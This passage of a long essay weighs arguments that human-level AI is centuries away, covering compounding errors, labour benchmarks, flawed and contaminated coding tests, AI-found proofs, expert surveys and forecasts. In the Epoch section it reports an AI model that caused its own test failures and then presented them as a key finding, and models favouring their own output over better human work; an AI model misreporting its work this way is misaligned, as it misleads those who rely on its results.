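Another argument starts from the length of real work. If a job takes $n$ steps, each step goes right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is $p^n$. A machine that is 99% reliable at each step gets through 100 steps only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of the time. With 99.9% reliability it succeeds 90% of the time. A system can therefore look almost perfect in short tests and still fail at most long jobs.

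A test of AI on sales work shows a similar pattern. The software company Rox gave 49 models 36 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Most of the leading models had average scores between 85% and 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Occasional misses on individual requirements could explain the gap. If a task had nine requirements and a model met each one 88% of the time, it would meet all nine 32% of the time. Rox sells software for sales teams, so its choice of tasks may not be neutral, but the arithmetic applies to any work that has to be right in every part.

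This is more a reason to expect slow progress than a permanent limit. A machine that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can do jobs ten times as long. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 693 steps.

The formula also leaves out error correction. People often make mistakes, but they notice and fix many of them. If a machine gets 1% of its steps wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, 99.9% of its steps end up right. The argument for a ceiling therefore depends on the claim that machines will always be worse than people at noticing mistakes. In programming and mathematics, a computer can detect many of these mistakes for them, but in other work the machine has to rely on its own judgement.

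### Rare situations and learning from few examples

A system that learns from records may fail when it has to handle something the records don't contain. Suppose an insurance office can receive 100,000 kinds of odd claim, each of which turns up once in a million claims. Then one claim in ten is odd in some way. If a machine trains on a million past claims, about 37% of the odd kinds will be missing from its data, and about one new claim in 27 will be of a missing kind.

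In this example more data nearly solves the problem. With ten million past claims, only about five kinds would be missing, and a claim of one of those kinds would come up once in 220,000. But real oddities aren't all equally common, and some are so rare that no archive contains them. Landgrebe and Smith think the world changes too constantly for any archive to be adequate. Human clerks haven't seen every kind of claim either, but they can usually work out what to do with an unfamiliar one. The important question is whether machines can learn to do that too.

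The forum post argues that AI systems learn far too slowly. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only about 23 years of total playing time, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. The post adds that AlphaStar stopped learning when its training ended. Some leading players suspected that its results levelled off because the few hundred people good enough to face it played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

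The comparison is somewhat unfair because a person who first opens StarCraft already knows what an army, a wall and an ambush are, and has a brain that evolution shaped for dealing with space and opponents. AlphaStar had to get all of that from the game. Language models are more like the person, because they have already learned from an enormous range of other tasks before they are given a new one. They can often pick up a new format or rule from a few examples in their input.

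ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in 2026, tests how efficiently a system can deal with something new. It puts the system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says there that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He considers this roughly human performance on the test, and says the model had become better at exploring unfamiliar surroundings and at learning how to explore them.

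The result is strong evidence against the claim that machine learning cannot cope with novelty. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next and compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. That exaggerates the improvement over earlier models, but it doesn't affect the comparison with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning. The more important limit is that the games are small and have definite solutions. The ARC Prize team itself cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

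### What happens when AI does paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

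When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* and found that 45.6% of the failures involved poor-quality work and 35.7% involved incomplete work. Scores have risen quickly since. The two highest scores below come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

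| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

An automation rate of 41.3% is about 99 projects, up from six projects thirteen months earlier. Some of the gain came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it on track during a long job, but a client would not care whether the scaffolding or the model had improved. As of November 2026, the scores showed no sign of a ceiling on this kind of work. They must level off eventually because no score can exceed 100%, but leveling off for that reason would not mean that AI had stopped improving.

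The index leaves out much of what workers do. Each project comes with a fixed brief, and the agent never has to find out what the client really wants, attend a meeting or remember the same client's preferences from last year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to get closer to an ordinary job by testing models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff listed the requirements for each task and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

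The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. Every result would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding, than at work that depended on judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This kind of mistake compounds, because everything built on the finding would also be wrong. In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style after seeing many examples. Its chart contained far too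 much information, while the one by Epoch's own designer was clean and simple.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a bad sign for error correction, since a worker who can't recognise better work has little chance of improving their own.

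The result of zero tasks partly reflects which tasks were left in the study. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If researchers drop tasks once machines can do them, machines will always fail at what is left. Epoch's employees are also specialists, and most adults would fail these tasks too. The study is good evidence that the best models can't yet replace a research organisation's staff, but weaker evidence that they fall short of an average person.

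Similarly, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence from another Epoch test that AI can't yet automate AI research. These findings don't show whether the shortfall is permanent. Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, which is a large gain for a single new version if the rounds are comparable.

### When a test has its own ceiling

Optimists often cite benchmark scores as evidence, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of those scores are worthless. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates. Each problem gives the model a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, but not the tests that its fix has to pass.

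By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed and appeared to be reaching a limit, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard problems from the benchmark. OpenAI chose these problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one.

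The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required details the model had no way of knowing. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, though the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in mathematical software, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

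Flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems means about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. A programmer who solved everything else and failed all of these would score

$$100\% - 16.4\% = 83.6\%,$$

hardly more than the best models already had. So the curve may have flattened mainly because the test was running out of problems that anyone could fairly solve.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that the models had seen some of the problems or answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix exactly from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a problem from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, it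 used its memory of the software's release notes to work out that the hidden tests would expect a particular setting.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher had judged 200 problems to be broken, and human engineers had counted 249, so the company estimated that about 30% were. If nobody could pass a broken problem honestly, the highest honest score would be about 70%, well below the best score. But some of the broken problems had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, so a score above 70% doesn't have to mean that a model had memorized solutions.

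Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems elsewhere. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could fill it in, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in all circumstances. When developers use one language model to grade another, the grader tends to give higher scores to answers that are long or cite authorities, whether or not they are correct.

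Even a test with fresh questions can mislead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company enters 20 equally good versions and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average.

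Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A benchmark score may track programming ability when nobody is trying to raise it. Once a company's reputation depends on the score, its engineers have reasons to raise it in ways that don't make the model a better programmer.

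The critique is largely right, but it isn't evidence of a limit on AI's abilities. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent. They predict that new tests, which developers can't train for, will provide evidence that machines cannot cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Unsolved problems test that prediction most clearly, because their answers can't be in the training data.

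### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every clue links two unknowns, and the value of either one fixes the value of the other. If all the clues are consistent, the puzzle is easy to solve. The conjecture is that when a few clues may be wrong, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold together from those in which hardly any can. If P and NP differ, this implies that no fast method can beat the best known approximations for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof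 introduces a completely new construction.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, it guarantees that a standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

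Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had done. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

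He published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already confirmed that Lean's statement of the hypothesis was the right one. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs, written in different languages, checked the logic.

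Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the check does not depend on another AI's judgment, because Lean's checker is a small program that applies fixed logical rules, without the guesswork of a language model. Anthropic's researchers later used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shortened version and found no errors.

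Contamination can't explain these proofs, because a model can't repeat an answer that isn't in its training text, and nobody had written these down. The training text did contain many of the ingredients, such as Stepanov's method, but human mathematicians also learn existing methods before combining them into something new. Goodhart's law can't explain much here either, because a proof that satisfies the checkers and proves the right statement is valid whatever the company's motives for wanting it.

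The 2025 forum post asked why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field in trillions of words of output. It suggested that a million times more data and computing might not be enough. The claim that they had produced no such idea was out of date within a year. Engadget mentions that OpenAI posted hundreds of other solutions to open mathematical problems in October, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that Fable 5.2 solved. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has also turned out to be wrong, at least in mathematics.

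The Riemann proof also shows how a machine can escape from compounding mistakes. Suppose that Claude had written 17 million lines with only one error per million, and had no way to find them. The chance of a flawless result would have been

$$0.999999^{17{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-17} \approx \frac{1}{24{,}000{,}000}.$$

But Lean rejects a faulty step, so Claude could try again until each one worked.

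Few jobs offer anything like that. No program can check whether a chart is clear, a research question is worth asking or a bereaved customer has been treated kindly, and Epoch's models did worst in these areas. Companies also announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve, so we can learn from famous proofs what AI can sometimes do, but very little about how often it fails. Finally, an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would have done something far beyond an average adult, but to be human-level it would also have to do the ordinary things an average adult does.

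### Learning on the job

By December 2026, the claims that machines can't handle new problems or produce new ideas were much weaker than they had been a year earlier. Compounding mistakes remained a serious obstacle mainly where no one can easily check each step. Diminishing returns still made progress expensive, but they had not stopped it, and they never implied a limit just below human ability. Another reason to expect a ceiling, that today's models hardly learn from their own work, had weakened much less.

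A new employee who is corrected in the first week rarely needs the same correction in the second month. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can keep notes and read them before each task. This works well for facts and simple rules, such as a client's address or a ban on red text. But people can't write down much of what they learn at work. Epoch's designers could show Fable 5.1 many good charts, and it still didn't recognize what made them good.

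Developers could instead keep adjusting the weights while the model works. But a neural network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting and have studied since the 1980s. A network also learns very little from any single correction. The forum post gives psychotherapy as an example of a skill with little data to learn from, because almost all sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons. Private business negotiations are another example.

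Good tests are scarce, so it is hard to tell how fast this is changing. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for learning and metacognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, which it needs to notice its mistakes. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, but no comparable result shows a model learning a job over several months as a person would.

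Machines can make up for slow learning by pooling the practice of many copies. Suppose that a model needs 2,500 years of practice to learn what a person learns in one, the ratio in the StarCraft example. If 10,000 copies do the same work, they collect that much practice in three months. Their developer can then train the next version on everything they did, and every copy of that version would have the skill. This could work for common jobs such as answering customers' questions, if the customers allow it and somebody records whether each answer was good.

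Gathering experience through many copies would not work for knowledge that exists in only one place, such as which of a factory's machines jams in damp weather, or how a particular head teacher likes to receive bad news. However many copies there are, they cannot gather 2,500 years of experience of one school. To match an ordinary employee there, a machine would have to learn from a handful of events, as people do. Human brains show that such learning is physically possible, so this limit would last for centuries only if nobody found a way to build that ability into a machine.

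## How well founded is a forecast of centuries?

If nobody has proved human-level AI impossible, the claim that it is centuries away has to be judged as a forecast. Few people have published forecasts of centuries, and their reasons differ.

### Where the long forecasts come from

Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries without brain emulation fits the results of a small poll he took himself, which AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes. Hanson didn't ask anyone to predict anything. He asked about ten AI experts how far their own branch of the field had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. Around half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and hardly any were higher. At a steady pace, the whole distance would then take

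$$\frac{20}{0.10}=200 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{20}{0.05}=400\ \text{years}.$$

This is a sensible way to ask, because people know more about their field's past than about its future. But ten people is a small sample, and the calculation assumes progress never speeds up. A field that covers 10% of the distance in its first 20 years, then doubles its pace every 20 years, covers the full distance in about 68 years. Only one of the six experts Hanson asked about acceleration had seen any.

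Larger surveys gave different answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 60% of researchers in 2023 thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first. They also asked a question like Hanson's, and when they projected each answer forward at a steady pace, the median area reached human level in 19 years. Human-level AI requires every area to reach that level, so the slowest areas matter more than the median one. Still, Hanson's method evidently doesn't always produce a forecast of centuries.

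Brooks's date of 2200 comes from interviews that the writer Martin Ford conducted for a book in 2018. Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. According to the extract Packt published (2018), five declined and most of the others wanted to stay anonymous. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks the latest. The Verge (2018) reported an average of 2099. Without Brooks the average would still be about 2093, so others also expected a long wait. But even Brooks gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 182 years.

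According to Axios, Brooks had written on his blog that AI was only 1% of the way to human intelligence. Kurzweil dismisses such reasoning as "engineer's pessimism" because he expects progress to be exponential. Getting from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. That would take about 166 years if ability doubled every 25 years, which is close to Brooks's answer, but only 33 years if it doubled every five. Nobody has a scale on which AI stood at 1% in 2018, so the figure doesn't support either estimate.

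Chalmers wrote "within centuries" only to be safe. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

People can doubt today's methods without expecting a long wait. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that current techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense. He still expected machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people within 20 to 50 years, because he thought someone would find better techniques.

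### What surveys of researchers show

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Outperforming workers at every task is a higher bar than human-level AI, because most workers are better at their jobs than an average adult would be.

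The table gives results from five surveys in AI Impacts' catalogue. Their definitions vary. The first, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), for example, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 leading AI researchers, 2013 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
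| 200 AI experts, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 296 machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 461 machine-learning researchers, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The surveys' dates for an even chance all fall between 2040 and 2061, but their dates for a 90% chance are more than two centuries apart. The researchers' combined forecast in 2023 left a 10% chance that machines would take until after 2186. So a wait of centuries is unlikely but not negligible in these surveys.

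The results are least reliable for distant dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Half of the participants gave probabilities only for dates up to 40 years ahead, so the shape of the curve determined their forecasts for later dates. A few people who expect a very long wait can also shift the average substantially.

Other participants, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave an even chance by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. The 2116 date is about 70 years later than the date for every task, which makes little sense because jobs are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before asking this group about every occupation, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps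 thinking about real jobs reminded people of difficulties they would overlook when asked about "every task". The answers also depended on the form of the question. Participants asked for the year matching a given probability put the even chance for every task 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

Nobody should rely on the exact dates when wording can add 70 years to an answer. The sample also has weaknesses. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, even with an offer of $50, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). People who are hopeful about AI may also be more likely to work in it. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that knowing a lot about AI doesn't prove that someone can forecast it well.

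Doubters often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought making language models bigger was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, argued that today's networks represent ideas so inefficiently that they need enormous amounts of data and still have gaps. He said ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting such gaps.

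But the researchers were judging one method, and the 76% figure doesn't measure when they expect AI to match the brain. Someone can think that bigger language models won't be enough and still expect the missing idea within ten years. Developers have also done more than make the models bigger. For example, they have added training in reasoning, which the same article described as a promising path.

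The newest large panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), repeats its questions as AI changes. It recruits much-cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy experts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, for 2030, they gave an average chance of 23% to rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A reader's comment on the announcement disputes that interpretation of the answers. If the interpretation is right, the experts were deeply divided about the next five years, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the next 300.

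### What 70 years without success imply

A doubter might ignore opinions and look only at the record. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and after 70 years they haven't succeeded. Suppose that every year brings the same chance $p$ of success, and that at the start any value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The chance of $n$ failed years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Averaged over all values of $p$, the chance that $n$ failed years will lead to $m$ more is

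$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

This is a form of Laplace's rule of succession, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. With 70 failed years behind us and 300 ahead,

$$\frac{71}{371}\approx 19\%.$$

Applied to this record, the formula gives about a one in five chance that nobody will succeed in the next three centuries, and an even chance that someone will succeed within 71 years, by 2097.

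Someone who is 95% sure that nobody will succeed in 300 years must believe in a far smaller yearly chance:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.017\%,$$

or about one in 5,850. Seventy failed years can't show that the chance is that small. If it were 1% a year, nearly 60 times as high, researchers would still have had about an even chance of failing for 70 years, but only a 5% chance of failing for the next 300. Laplace's rule would justify 95% confidence only after about 5,700 years of failure, which is longer than people have been able to write.

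The model leaves out a great deal. For example, it treats 1960 and 2026 as equal attempts, although far more people, money and computing power go into AI now. Suppose we count effort instead of years, and effort doubles every five years. Total effort so far then also doubles about every five years, so Laplace's rule gives an even chance of success within the next five. This estimate is hardly more trustworthy than the 19%, but it shows how much the forecast depends on what counts as an attempt.

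The model also leaves out the possibility that the task is impossible. Someone who began in 1956 with a 10% suspicion that human-level AI was impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace, would now be 89% sure of it. The suspicion grows so fast because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too hopeful and makes each failure surprising. By 2025, when the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof, the same calculation would have made someone with the same initial doubt 95% sure that nobody would ever prove it, but Alpöge and Claude proved it in 2026.

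A more careful calculation starts from a much lower probability of success and accounts for the growing effort put into AI. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* gives its central estimates as an 8% chance of world-transforming AI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. That leaves an 80% chance that such AI comes after 2100 or never, and this is the best base rate a doubter could cite. But the calculation deliberately leaves out what AI can do, so anyone who uses it in 2026 needs a reason to set recent progress aside.

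### The shortest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, thinks human-level AI is very close, at least for office work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

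Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts how METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. METR plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three better than any public model. From about October 2025, the scores rose roughly twice as fast as before. METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. More computing power didn't explain it, and METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

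Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so high a figure by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They then extended the trends in several ways. If progress continues at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027. If the productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.

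The evidence is weaker than the dates suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The speed-up also concerns tasks that are easy to measure, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict such forecasts. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasters' curves implied.

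OpenAI's figures partly support both views. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. They are improving fast but still fail at most tasks that would take a person more than four hours. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he thinks the danger is urgent.

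The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts often. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over programming. At the end of that year the group postponed its dates and put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly moved in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and jumped forward in November. A date that a single report can move by three years was never well established, although forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes.

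White-collar work is only part of what an average adult can do, so the forecast could come true while robots still struggled to change a bed. But it is still a serious problem for the long forecasts, which assume that people will have to find every missing idea themselves. If machines take over even part of that search, the pace of the past 70 years is a poor guide to the next 70, and anyone defending a long forecast has to explain why the machines would get stuck too.

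### Who has been right so far?

Optimists have a poor record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Chalmers mentions two other failed predictions. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would exist by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021.

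Most researchers were more cautious than these famous examples suggest. AI Impacts notes that when Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992. Almost another third chose 2022, and the rest chose later dates. The 1992 and 2022 forecasts were too early, but the typical respondent expected a longer wait than researchers do now. *Timeline of AI timelines* describes a 2016 survey of 80 researchers in which nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, which proved correct, and a quarter thought it would never come.

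Brooks has the best-documented record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored himself every year since. In July 2026 he judged that he could already settle every prediction dated before 2030, which left 19 open. He was right that driverless taxis would spread more slowly than their makers promised, and that no robot would soon be able to help old people wash and get out of bed. When he was wrong, he had usually been too hopeful. For example, he expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, which he now thinks unlikely, and he expected research funders to recognise the shortage of carers.

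This is a good reason to take Brooks seriously on how fast machines come into use, but it is weaker support for the year 2200. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can be wrong only if it happens sooner. He expects to count his prediction of no permanent colony on Mars before 2036 as correct, though he now calls that date wildly optimistic. Most of the list also concerns products and services, and hardly any of it concerns AI's ability to do desk work. His predictions for the nearest milestones on the way to human-level AI are still unresolved. He predicted that an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048.

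Sceptics have done worse when they named a mental ability that machines would lack, as Bender and Koller did with simple sums. Mathematics is the clearest recent case. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The researchers placed only a few more than ten years away, including solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 a quarter of the experts on the longitudinal panel still gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and its solution came about 14 years before that deadline, though a single event can't refute a 30% forecast. Some respondents to the 2025 survey on scaling had also cited the fact that GPT-5 had not appeared as a sign that progress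 was stalling, but OpenAI released it later that year.

Short forecasts have done better than either camp's long ones. In early 2025 a group of forecasters predicted how AI would progress that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median answers were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. The same group expected machines to beat humans at every cognitive task by about 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who worry about the technology's consequences. Their success lends the 2030 date a little support, but predicting next year's scores mostly means extending a recent trend, and nobody knows what score corresponds to human level.

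In 2021, Kokotajlo made a more ambitious forecast, describing each year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of its first four years. That is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT, although the blog's author, Scott Alexander, is not a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*. Anthropic has made another bold forecast, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6% and sets out what would have to happen for it to come true.

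### Slow to spread, quick to invent

Brooks's strongest argument is about how long new technology takes to matter. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, written in August 2026, he says that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | Brooks's example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, about 60 years in the making |
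| Hype | Months to a few years | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

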